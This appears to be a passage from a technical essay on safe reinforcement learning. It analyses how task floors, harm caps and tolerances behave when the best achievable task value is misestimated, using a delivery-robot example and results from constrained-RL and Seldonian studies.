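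Solutions fitted to sampled scenarios also end up on the edge of a constraint, so without a margin they should violate it about half the time or more on fresh data. Margins make violations much rarer. In Nemirovski and Shapiro's investment problem, the portfolios built with some protection missed their profit targets in 0.1% to 4.3% of simulations, where up to 5% was allowed. A missed profit target is a violation of the task floor, and these rates don't measure harm.

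### A best value frozen during training

A learning agent has to estimate the best value while its own policy is still changing. The policy-based method of Skalse and colleagues handles this by overwriting a stored score, k, with the current policy's estimated score on the top objective until that score converges. After that k is frozen, and the agent must keep its score at or above k − τ, where τ is the tolerance. A multiplier λ enforces the requirement:

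λ ← max{0, λ + η(k − τ − current score)}

Here η is a small learning rate. The policy then improves a weighted sum in which the top objective counts λ times as much as the next one. The multiplier λ changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy can adapt to each new weight.

Suppose the task comes first, τ is held at 10, and the agent freezes k at 112, although the delivery robot can achieve only 100. The floor is then 102. With η = 0.01 and λ starting at zero, the robot first takes the slow route and falls 32 short, which raises λ to 0.32 and moves the robot to the middle route. There it falls 12 short at each update, so λ climbs to 0.44, 0.56 and then 0.68. Above 0.6 the robot prefers the fast route, so after four updates it switches to that route and does 10 units of harm. It still misses the floor by 2 every time, so λ keeps rising and the robot never switches back. With the correct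 floor of 90, λ would have stopped rising once the robot settled on the middle route.

Freezing k too early usually has the opposite effect, because a half-trained policy scores below the best one. If k freezes at 80, the floor is 70 and the robot takes the slow route. It does no harm, but it delivers 20 less than the customer's floor of 90. A designer who sees only the harm figures might think this agent works well.

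Random error in the recorded score can also cause violations, even when training has converged on the best policy. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 3. About half of all training runs then freeze a score that is too high, and the resulting agents do extra harm in every later delivery. The other half freeze one that is too low, so their agents break the task floor every time. The violation rate within a single run is either 0% or 100%, so measuring the 50% rate across runs requires repeating the training, not just testing one agent for thousands of episodes.

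The convergence theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies only in the limit, after each objective has converged, so it doesn't cover estimates frozen earlier. Their main experiments don't test early freezing either. They ran each algorithm ten times per environment with safety as the first objective, so the frozen number was an estimate of the lowest achievable harm. Freezing it too early would set the limit on harm too high. The policy-based versions showed no sign of this in the pole-balancing task, where they reduced harm more aggressively than the other safe methods and earned less reward.

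At the busy intersection, where no method could reduce collisions, the agents still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. With the order reversed, an agent that couldn't learn its task would fail in a reasonable way, because it would record a low best score, have an easy floor to meet and work on reducing harm.

### Learning a floor from experience

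Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, analyse constrained MDPs in which the agent doesn't know the threshold. The agent maximises reward while keeping a second total, called utility, above a floor, and it sees only noisy readings of that floor as it acts. Their algorithm, SPOT, averages the readings from a window of recent episodes that lengthens as training continues. It then adds or subtracts a confidence radius. For a state and action that the agent has visited N times, the radius is

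2n √(log(M/q) / N)

where n is the number of steps per episode, q is the permitted probability of error, and M is the product of the numbers of constraints, states, actions, steps and episodes. With one constraint, 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 100,000 episodes and q = 5%, the radius is still almost 1 after 10,000 visits, on a scale from 0 to 10.

Adding the radius gives a strict floor, which Zuo and He call pessimistic, and subtracting it gives an optimistic one. In their analysis, strict thresholds reduce violations but increase the loss of reward, and optimistic thresholds do the reverse. When the constraint is a task floor, pessimism protects task performance but allows more harm, as do the other margins that tighten the floor, although Zuo and He describe it as the safe choice. They also suggest blending the two thresholds with a weight between 0 and 1, but their theorems cover only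 the weights 0 and 1 themselves.

For both settings, Zuo and He prove that the total shortfall over T episodes grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but this can take a long time. One term of the bound, averaged over episodes, is √(S B n⁴ / T), where S is the number of states, B is the largest number of states that can follow any one action, and n is the number of steps. For 100 states, 10 steps and B = 5, ignoring constants and logarithms, this term falls to 1 only after 5 million episodes. Real agents may do much better than the bound, but their analysis is theoretical and includes no measured rates to compare with it.

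A bound on the total also allows good episodes to cancel bad ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, call this soft violation, and they contrast it with hard violation, which adds up only the shortfalls. SPOT controls the soft kind. A robot with a floor of 90 that delivers 80 and 100 on alternate days has zero soft violation, yet it breaks the floor on half of all days. If it does the least harm possible at each level, its harm alternates between 2 and 10 and averages 6. A steady 90 would give a customer the same long-run average performance with a harm of only 4.

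Controlling hard violation may reduce reward. Zhou and colleagues study agents that must also learn how to represent their surroundings. Their bound on lost reward over K episodes grows like √K when they control soft violation and like K^(3/4) when they control hard violation. For a million episodes, K^(3/4) is about 32 times √K. These are upper limits, so the true difference could be smaller. They also note that even a bound on hard violation doesn't make every training episode safe.

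Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, bound how far a single finished policy can fall short of a utility floor b. Their planner knows b but must estimate the transition probabilities by sampling from a simulator. Working backwards from the last step, it chooses action probabilities that maximise reward while keeping the estimated worst-case utility at or above b minus a small slack. If the slack is ε/2 and the planner has enough samples, the true worst-case utility falls short of b by at most ε, with high probability. Half of that ε covers the slack, and the other half covers estimation error.

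This slack loosens the constraint, so it differs from the margins that protect a floor. A designer who wants no shortfall at all has to raise b by ε. If b is V̂ − δ, the error in the best value comes on top, and the customer's loss is at most

δ − e + ε

With δ = 10 and ε = 1, the loss can reach 16 if the best task performance is underestimated by 5. If it is overestimated by 5, the loss can't exceed 6, and the robot's harm is then at least 6.4. More samples reduce ε but don't change e, the error in the estimate of the best performance.

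The required number of samples grows with 1/ε² and with the fifth power of the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 32. For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1, about 40 million samples are needed, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Ganguly and Ghosh also prove that in robust constrained problems, a policy that depends only on the current state can be worse than one that also depends on the utility collected so far. Their agent therefore tracks how much more utility it needs. When no actions can meet the remaining requirement, it takes the action with the highest estimated utility. If the task floor were impossible to meet, this agent too would ignore harm, and the algorithm would finish normally.

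### Harm caps on learned policies

Most measured violation rates for learned policies are for caps on harm. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies offline learning, in which the agent learns only from recorded data. Its method first trains a policy to minimize harm, then continues training the same network to maximize reward while a multiplier penalizes harm above the cap. Both phases keep the policy close to the behavior in the data.

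Their safety theorem limits the harm of the policy from the first phase to

c + constant × k √C √(w l log w + log(1/q)) / ((1 − γ)² √n)

where c is the cap, k is the largest penalty in one step, w and l are the network's numbers of parameters and layers, n is the number of records, and q is the probability that the bound fails. C measures how poorly the data cover the situations the learned policy gets into, and equals 1 at best. The extra term halves when the amount of data quadruples.

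The discount factor makes this term very large. LexiSafe's experiments use γ = 0.995, so dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the error by 40,000. For a three-layer network with 20,000 parameters, a million records, perfect coverage, a constant of 1 and penalties of at most 1 per step, the theorem limits harm to about 31,000 above the cap. Total discounted harm can never exceed 200, and the extra term would fall below that only with about 24 billion records. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be loose for deep networks. The theorem also covers only the first phase. For the policy that would actually be used, the researchers assume that the network keeps what it learned about safety while it learns to earn reward, and they check this by experiment.

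The experiments are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues compared six methods on 12 simulated control tasks and reported average harm as a multiple of the cap. Each average for their own method covers 250 test runs. The following table shows how many caps each method broke.

| Method | Caps broken, of 12 | Highest harm, as a multiple of the cap | Average normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 8 | 7.58 | 0.52 |
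| CPQ | 5 | 2.66 | 0.16 |
| BC-Safe | 3 | 1.46 | 0.61 |
| FISOR | 0 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LSPC-O | 0 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| LexiSafe | 0 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The first three methods broke 16 of 36 caps. Yang and colleagues blame COptiDICE's poor results on inaccurate estimates of the correction for differences between the data and the learned policy. They suggest that CPQ distorts its value estimates by penalising unfamiliar actions. BC-Safe imitates only the safe examples in the data and sometimes has too few of them. LexiSafe earned the most reward of the six methods and kept every average below the cap, but it came closer to the cap than the other two methods that broke none. With an average of 0.92, many individual runs could still be above 1, and the comparison doesn't report what share were.

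### Average harm and single episodes on CarGoal1

That share can be large. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) measured it in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* on CarGoal1, a standard test in which a simulated car has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The benchmark caps average harm at 25 per episode. Their algorithm, UCP, constrains the average excess, which counts only the harm above the budget in each episode, so a harmless episode can't make up for a bad one. They compared it with variants that constrain average harm. Each row of the table covers five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

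| What the constraint limits | Training | Return | Average harm | Episodes above 25 | Average harm in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess (UCP) | One policy for all budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess | Separate policy per budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average | One policy for all budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Average | Separate policy per budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
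| Average, no running total of harm | Separate policy per budget | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

All five agents keep average harm within the benchmark's cap of 25, so by that standard the violation rate is zero. In individual episodes, however, the three agents with a constraint on average harm exceed the cap about a third of the time, and harm in those episodes is roughly twice the cap. Constraining the excess over the cap makes violations rarer and smaller but doesn't eliminate them, and it lowers return by 0.7 to 6.7. UCP still exceeds the cap in 9.4% of episodes, by an average of 6.4. Its average excess across all episodes is 0.6, although its constraint formally permits only 0.000001.

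This tiny number is a tolerance on violations, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested its effect. The algorithm raises its multiplier when the average excess is above the tolerance and lowers it when the average excess is below. Excess can't be negative, so with a tolerance of zero the multiplier never falls, and a few bad episodes early in training make the agent permanently overly cautious. Each cell of the table gives the return, then the average harm.

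| Tolerance | Budget 0 | Budget 5 | Budget 15 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3, 0.8 | 26.8, 1.1 | 31.7, 4.7 | 32.8, 10.0 |
| 0.000001 | 26.2, 1.5 | 30.1, 2.2 | 32.2, 6.4 | 33.3, 11.0 |
| 0.0001 | 28.4, 1.8 | 31.2, 2.5 | 33.0, 7.1 | 33.9, 11.5 |

At a budget of 0, raising the tolerance from zero to 0.0001 more than doubles the return and adds 1.0 to average harm. At a budget of 25, it adds 1.1 to the return and 1.5 to harm. The added harm is thousands of times the added tolerance, so it comes from how the tolerance changes learning, not from harm the tolerance directly permits. A designer has to measure the trained agent's harm because the size of the tolerance doesn't predict it. These tolerances also differ from δ because they apply to the harm cap and set no minimum for task performance.

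### Why learners underestimate harm

UCP is an off-policy method, meaning that it learns partly from stored experience of its earlier policies. It therefore has little data about the new behavior it is considering. If it looks for actions with low estimated harm, it will tend to pick the ones whose harm it has underestimated. Q-learning overestimates the value of actions for a similar reason, and in both cases the errors can build up from step to step.

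Under a harm cap, underestimating harm raises the true harm allowed by the same amount. If the delivery robot has a cap of 4 and underestimates the harm of every policy by 1, it will choose a policy with a true harm of 5.

The results for another simulated robot, Point, are consistent with this. On eight navigation tasks with a cap of 25, the three variants that constrain average harm exceeded the cap in 14 of 24 cases. Most of these averages were between 25 and 30, but the variant without a running total averaged 54.9 on one task. The two variants that constrain the excess never averaged more than 15.7.

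Moghimi and Ávila Pires didn't compare estimated harm with true harm, so their results don't prove that underestimation caused the overshoots. It is plausible, though, because UCP trains two separate estimates of future reward and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating reward, but trains only one estimate of future harm and has no similar protection against underestimating it. But UCP also updates its multiplier from harm measured in fresh episodes, which should eventually correct a steady underestimate. Training may simply have ended before the multiplier settled.

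To avoid underestimating harm, LexiSafe gives underestimates a weight of 0.7 and overestimates a weight of 0.3 when it fits its harm estimate. For normally distributed noise, this puts the estimate about a third of a standard deviation above the mean. That may help explain why LexiSafe broke no caps, although Yang and colleagues didn't test it without the asymmetric weights.

### Errors added to V* on purpose

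None of these studies adds a known error to V* and then measures harm under a task-first rule, and no other published experiment appears to do so. The closest substitute is an experiment that varies the tolerance, since overestimating V* acts like reducing the tolerance. Saisubramanian and colleagues cut the slack to 40% of its computed value, in effect overestimating V* by 60% of the slack, and the average penalty tended to rise. The slack sweeps of Miura and colleagues can be interpreted the same way.

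These substitutes cover only a constant error in an otherwise exact model. They leave out a frozen score that drifts from the current policy's estimate, errors that differ from state to state, and errors that V̂ partly shares with the candidates. Space Traders included noisy value estimates, but with a fixed threshold that didn't depend on V*.

The 16 broken harm caps out of 36 can't be converted into the missing violation rate for the task-first rule, because the two rules are sensitive to different errors. If a learner underestimates the harm of every policy by the same amount, a harm cap becomes too loose. A task-first agent would still choose the same policy, because it only ranks policies by harm, so the error would change only the harm it reports. An overestimate of V* increases a task-first agent's harm but has no effect on an agent with a fixed cap. The broken caps do suggest that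 learned estimates are often wrong by enough to matter, and V̂ would have to come from the same networks and training methods.

The experiment would take little compute, because in a small grid like the one with the box and the rug, a planner can compute V* and the whole harm curve exactly. Researchers could then add errors from −δ to 2δ to V*, let the agent plan or learn with the altered value, and measure its task value and harm in the true model. For an exact planner that can randomise, harm should follow h(δ − e) up to e = δ. The results for learning agents, and for errors beyond δ, are much harder to predict.

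## Rules that depend less on the best task value

A designer who doesn't trust V̂ can give it less influence. A harm-cap rule limits harm directly, and a safety-first rule minimises harm, then allows a little more of it to improve task performance. A designer who keeps the task-first rule can calculate the tolerance from the best policy that does no harm. A designer can also set both a minimum task value and a maximum harm, and have the planner report when no policy meets both.

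The table shows the delivery robot's results under each rule when the planner estimates the best task value as 95, 100 or 105. The true best value is 100, the planner's other information is exact, and the robot may choose its route at random. Each cell gives the task value, then the harm.

| Rule | V̂ = 95 | V̂ = 100 | V̂ = 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task first, tolerance of 10 | 85, 3 | 90, 4 | 95, 7 |
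| Harm cap of 4 | 90, 4 | 90, 4 | 90, 4 |
| Safety first, tolerance of 4 on harm | 90, 4 | 90, 4 | 90, 4 |
| Task first, tolerance from the harm-free route | 70, 0 | 70, 0 | 70, 0 |
| The same, with the tolerance limited to 20 | 75, 1 | 80, 2 | 85, 3 |
| Value of at least 85 and harm of at most 5 | 85, 3 | 85, 3 | 85, 3 |
| Value of at least V̂ − 10 and harm of at most 5 | 85, 3 | 90, 4 | no policy qualifies |

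In the last two rows, the robot chooses the least harmful policy that meets both requirements. Four of the rules give the same result whatever V̂ is, but they rely on other estimates, which can also be wrong.

### Capping harm

The harm-cap rule doesn't use V̂, so errors in V̂ can't change the permitted harm. Errors in the estimated values of individual policies can still make the robot pick a slower route than necessary, but only from the routes within the cap.

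The size of the harms also affects which route a robot takes under this rule. If every harm were a thousand times larger, a robot with a cap of 4 would take the slow route 999 times in 1,000, while a task-first robot would stay on the middle route.

However, under a harm cap, an error in estimating harm changes the true harm by the same amount. Overestimates and underestimates change the task value for the customer by different amounts. With a cap of 4, underestimating harm by 1 raises the robot's task value from 90 to 91.7, while overestimating it by 1 lowers the value to 85.

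When the robot has more routes to choose from, it is more likely to pick one whose harm the planner has underestimated. Suppose the robot has to commit to one route, and besides the usual three there are 20 routes worth 92 that each do 6 units of harm. If the planner's harm estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, each of these 20 routes has a 2.3% chance of appearing to be within the cap. There is a 37% chance that at least one does, in which case the robot prefers it to the middle route because it is worth more.

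The cap may also be impossible to meet. For example, no policy meets a cap of 3 if the slow route is closed. A learning algorithm that enforces the cap with a multiplier would then choose the middle route, which does the least harm of the remaining routes. With an impossible task floor, the robot would instead take the fast route.

### Safety first, with a tolerance on harm

A safety-first rule maximises task value while keeping harm within a set tolerance of the least achievable harm. The delivery robot's least achievable harm is 0, so with a tolerance of 4 the rule selects the middle route.

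Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, applies this ordering action by action to agents that must obey rules such as speed limits. The agent learns two values for each action, the expected reward and the expected number of violations, with the violations counted as negative. Alcaraz illustrates the method with three actions.

| Action | Violation value | Reward value |
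|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Without a tolerance, the agent picks a, the only action with no expected violations. With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent can pick any action with a violation value of at least −0.3. Only a and c qualify, and the agent picks c for its higher reward.

No error in the rewards can make this agent choose b, because b would fail the test on violations even if the agent overestimated its reward as 1,000. Now suppose the agent puts reward first, with a tolerance of 5. The best reward is 20, so the threshold is 15. Both b and c qualify, and the agent picks c because it has fewer expected violations. If the agent overestimates b's reward by 5%, as 21, the threshold rises to 16, only b qualifies, and the expected violations are five times as high.

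Errors in the violation values still affect the safety-first agent. If each value can be off by 0.1, an action with up to 0.5 expected violations might qualify. The agent might also reject c and so lose 5 units of reward.

The least harm is often easier to estimate than the best task value because harm usually can't fall below zero. If a planner has found a policy that does no harm, the minimum is zero. If it instead takes the lowest of several noisy harm scores, its estimate of the minimum will tend to be too low. This is the optimizer's curse again, but here it tightens the limit on harm. A learner that hasn't yet found its safest policy overestimates the minimum and allows too much harm.

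Measuring harm from the minimum also cancels errors that all policies share. Suppose the simulator omits a scrape at the front door that adds 1 to the harm of every route. Under a fixed cap of 4, the robot takes the middle route and does 5 units of harm, which exceeds the cap by 1. Under the safety-first rule it does the same, but 5 is 4 above the true minimum of 1, as the designer intended. The limit also rises when the safest options disappear. If the slow route closes, the minimum becomes 4 and the robot may do up to 8 units of harm.

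Percentage tolerances work badly here. Skalse and colleagues suggest a fixed fraction of the best value, but this gives a tolerance of zero if the best policy causes no violations. Alcaraz instead suggests a percentage of the range between the best and worst actions. For the three actions above, 10% of the range gives a threshold of −0.1 (the thesis prints it as 0.1), and only action a qualifies. If the agent could also take a disastrous action with 12 expected violations, the threshold would fall to −1.2 and the agent would choose b, even though it would never take the disastrous action.

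In a simulated taxi task, Alcaraz's agent with a tolerance of 1 cut across a stretch of pavement and earned more reward, but committed one violation. The agent without a tolerance didn't take the shortcut. However, a tolerance of 1 doesn't limit the taxi to one violation per trip, because the filter applies the tolerance separately at each step.

### Measuring the tolerance from a harm-free policy

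The slack algorithm of Saisubramanian and colleagues sets the tolerance to V̂ − V₀, where V₀ is the value of the best harm-free policy. For the robot, V₀ is 70, so the required task value is

V̂ − (V̂ − 70) = 70

whatever V̂ is. At estimates of 95, 100 and 105, the tolerance is 25, 30 and 35, and the robot takes the slow route each time.

If several policies within the slack do equally little harm, the algorithm picks the one that performs the task best. When a harm-free policy exists within the slack, the algorithm therefore selects the best harm-free policy, as a harm cap of zero would, and the planner doesn't need V̂.

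V̂ matters again if the user limits the tolerance. Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user set the slack when the calculated value is more than the user will accept. With a limit of L, the requirement becomes

max{ V₀, V̂ − L }

With L = 20, the limit binds at all three estimates, and harm ranges from 1 to 3. With L = 30, the limit binds only at V̂ = 105, where the requirement rises to 75 and harm rises to 1. V̂ also matters when no harm-free policy can complete the task, because the user then chooses the slack.

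For the errors to cancel, the planner must also use the same V̂ to calculate the tolerance and the requirement. Suppose an engineer calculates a tolerance of 25 in a simulator that puts the best value at 95, and the robot later learns its own estimate of 105. The requirement is then 105 − 25 = 80, and the harm is 2. If the simulator's estimate is 105 and the robot's is 95, the requirement is 60 and the robot does no harm. If the two estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 3, harm averages about 0.3 instead of 0.

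A per-action filter can break the guarantee even when every value is exact. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the slack as a limit on the total loss of task value but apply it through such a filter. If the vase at the first step is the only thing the robot could damage, the algorithm correctly sets δ to 0.6, the value lost by taking the detour. At γ = 0.95, the discount factor in their experiments, the filter allows a loss of only 0.03 per action, so it rules out the detour and the robot breaks the vase. Their method still reduced side effects substantially in their experiments, but a designer who wants the guarantee should apply the slack to the total.

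A harm model that misses a harmful action causes a more serious failure. If the model omits the paintwork damage on the middle route, the planner calculates 90 as the best harm-free value. The robot then does 4 units of harm at every V̂, while the planner reports none.

The agent's ways of learning about harm are likely to leave such gaps. In one version of the experiments, people disapproved only of severe side effects, so the agent never learned about mild ones. The agent also learns nothing from demonstrations about situations that the demonstrator didn't visit. In another test, the agent knew whether it was pushing the box but not what kind of floor it was on, so it couldn't learn which pushes dirtied the rug. If it concluded that all pushing was harmful, the algorithm would find no harm-free policy, and the user would have to choose the slack.

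Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that an approximate solver may miss the minimum slack. This warning mainly concerns errors in V₀, because an error in V̂ cancels as long as V̂ is at least V₀. If the solver finds a harm-free policy worth only 65, the requirement falls to 65 and the robot still does no harm. An optimistic bound on V₀ would raise the requirement and cause harm, so designers should use the value of a policy that the solver has found.

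### Testing a floor and a cap on held-out data

All of these rules can act on a policy whose estimated harm or task value is wrong. A planner can reduce this risk by testing its choice on fresh data and refusing to return a policy that fails. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), call algorithms with such a guarantee Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines one or more measures of undesirable behavior, gᵢ, which are above zero when the behavior is unacceptable. The algorithm must then satisfy

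Pr( gᵢ(policy returned) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − qᵢ for every i

The probability is over the data, so if the designer repeated the whole process many times with new data, at most a share qᵢ of the returned policies would break constraint i. For a robot with a task floor of 85 and a harm cap of 5, the two measures are 85 − V(π) and H(π) − 5.

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits its data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate that should perform well and pass the test, and the other to calculate a pessimistic bound on each measure. If all the bounds are at or below zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

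Testing only one candidate avoids the risk that one of many unacceptable policies passes by luck.

Suppose the robot's candidate is the middle route, and individual runs have a standard deviation of 30 in task value and 5 in harm. If the planner tests each requirement at 95% confidence, and errors are approximately normal and independent, the route passes both tests only about a third of the time with 100 runs, but about 95% of the time with 400. Too little data therefore mainly causes the planner to reject good policies.

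These figures rely on a normal approximation. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use such approximations quasi-Seldonian. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation but needs far more data. If harm in a run can range from 0 to 50, it needs about 22,000 runs to match the margin the normal approximation gives with 400.

The experiments by Thomas and colleagues included a simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes, in which the policy sets the insulin dose before a meal. The constraint required low blood sugar to be no more common than under the initial policy. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that broke this constraint, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

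In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models, with a cap on the average harmfulness of responses. Evaluating many versions of a model on the same data makes the planner overestimate the chance of passing the final test, so they trained against a stricter cap than the one used in that test. They permitted a failure rate of 10% and found no failures in 30 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9.5%.

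They also compared the method with one that enforces the cap during training but doesn't test the result. Both produced safe models at the three loosest of five caps, but the method without the test failed at the two strictest. They ran this comparison only once. The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of users' prompts stays the same after deployment.

A held-out test can't correct a faulty measure of harm. Chittepu and colleagues scored responses with a model trained on human judgments, and used the same model in the safety test. If that scoring model consistently missed one kind of harmful response, fresh prompts wouldn't reveal the mistake. As a separate check, they had GPT-4 compare responses to 100 prompts. It judged the tested model's response more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about rare harms.

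If the floor is V̂ − 10 instead of 85, any error in V̂ shifts the floor used in the test by the same amount. At V̂ = 105, the robot needs a task value of 95, which requires at least 7 units of harm, so no policy can also meet the cap of 5. The planner finds no solution, whereas under the task-first rule the robot would have done 7 units of harm.

Refusing to return a policy is safe only if there is an acceptable fallback. Thomas and colleagues suggest keeping the existing policy, and acknowledge that their formulation may not be viable where the system has to make some other decision. An algorithm that always refuses satisfies every constraint, so designers need to measure how often theirs returns a policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solutions but can't regulate a policy that somebody else trained.

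### Relative tolerances or fixed limits

Fixed limits are harder to choose than the robot example suggests. Miura and colleagues argue that designers need to know suitable limits in advance, and that too strict a limit leaves no solution. They think that for some problems it is easier to choose how far performance may fall below the best. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that a designer may want the safest possible policy without knowing how safe any policy can be.

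The argument from convenience still partly holds when V* is uncertain, because a designer can write "10 below the best" without knowing the building. But if the estimate of the best value may be anything from 95 to 105, the actual floor is between 85 and 95 and the harm is between 3 and 7. A designer who used a tolerance because a floor was hard to choose therefore gets a floor that depends on the estimation error.

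The argument from feasibility is weaker because the guarantee that some policy always qualifies fails when V* is overestimated by more than the tolerance. A relative floor may then be impossible to meet only because the estimate of V* is bad. If a fixed cap on harm is impossible to meet and the harm estimates are right, the designer at least learns that no policy can keep harm in the building that low.

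The designer in Skalse and colleagues' argument can't specify safety in advance, so the argument supports a tolerance above the least achievable harm but not one below the best task value. A safety-first rule adapts to each building, as Skalse and colleagues want, and errors in V̂ can't affect it.

Relative floors have an advantage when a robot works in many different buildings, since a fixed floor of 85 may be trivial in one and impossible in another. A designer can keep this advantage while adding a fixed harm cap as an outer limit. Suppose V̂ has a normal error with a standard deviation of 3, and the floor is V̂ − 10. With a cap of 5, no policy meets both the floor and the cap if V̂ is more than 1.7 too high, which happens in about 29% of cases. With a cap of 7, the two conflict only if V̂ is more than 5 too high, which happens in about 5% of cases. The looser cap therefore lets the robot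 work in almost all buildings, and people can examine the rest before it does any damage there.

A relative limit can also be set against an existing policy instead of the best one. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) use data collected under a known baseline policy to look for a new policy that, with high probability, does at least as well on every objective. They tested the method on a simulated grid and on hospital data about treating sepsis with fluids and blood-pressure drugs. For the robot, the baseline policy would set both the minimum task performance and the maximum harm.

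The optimizer's curse doesn't inflate the baseline's value, because the planner averages the results of a single policy. If the baseline is the middle route, a new route worth 93 with a harm of 3 would qualify. But if the robot has always taken the fast route, any replacement must be worth at least 100, so neither safer route qualifies.
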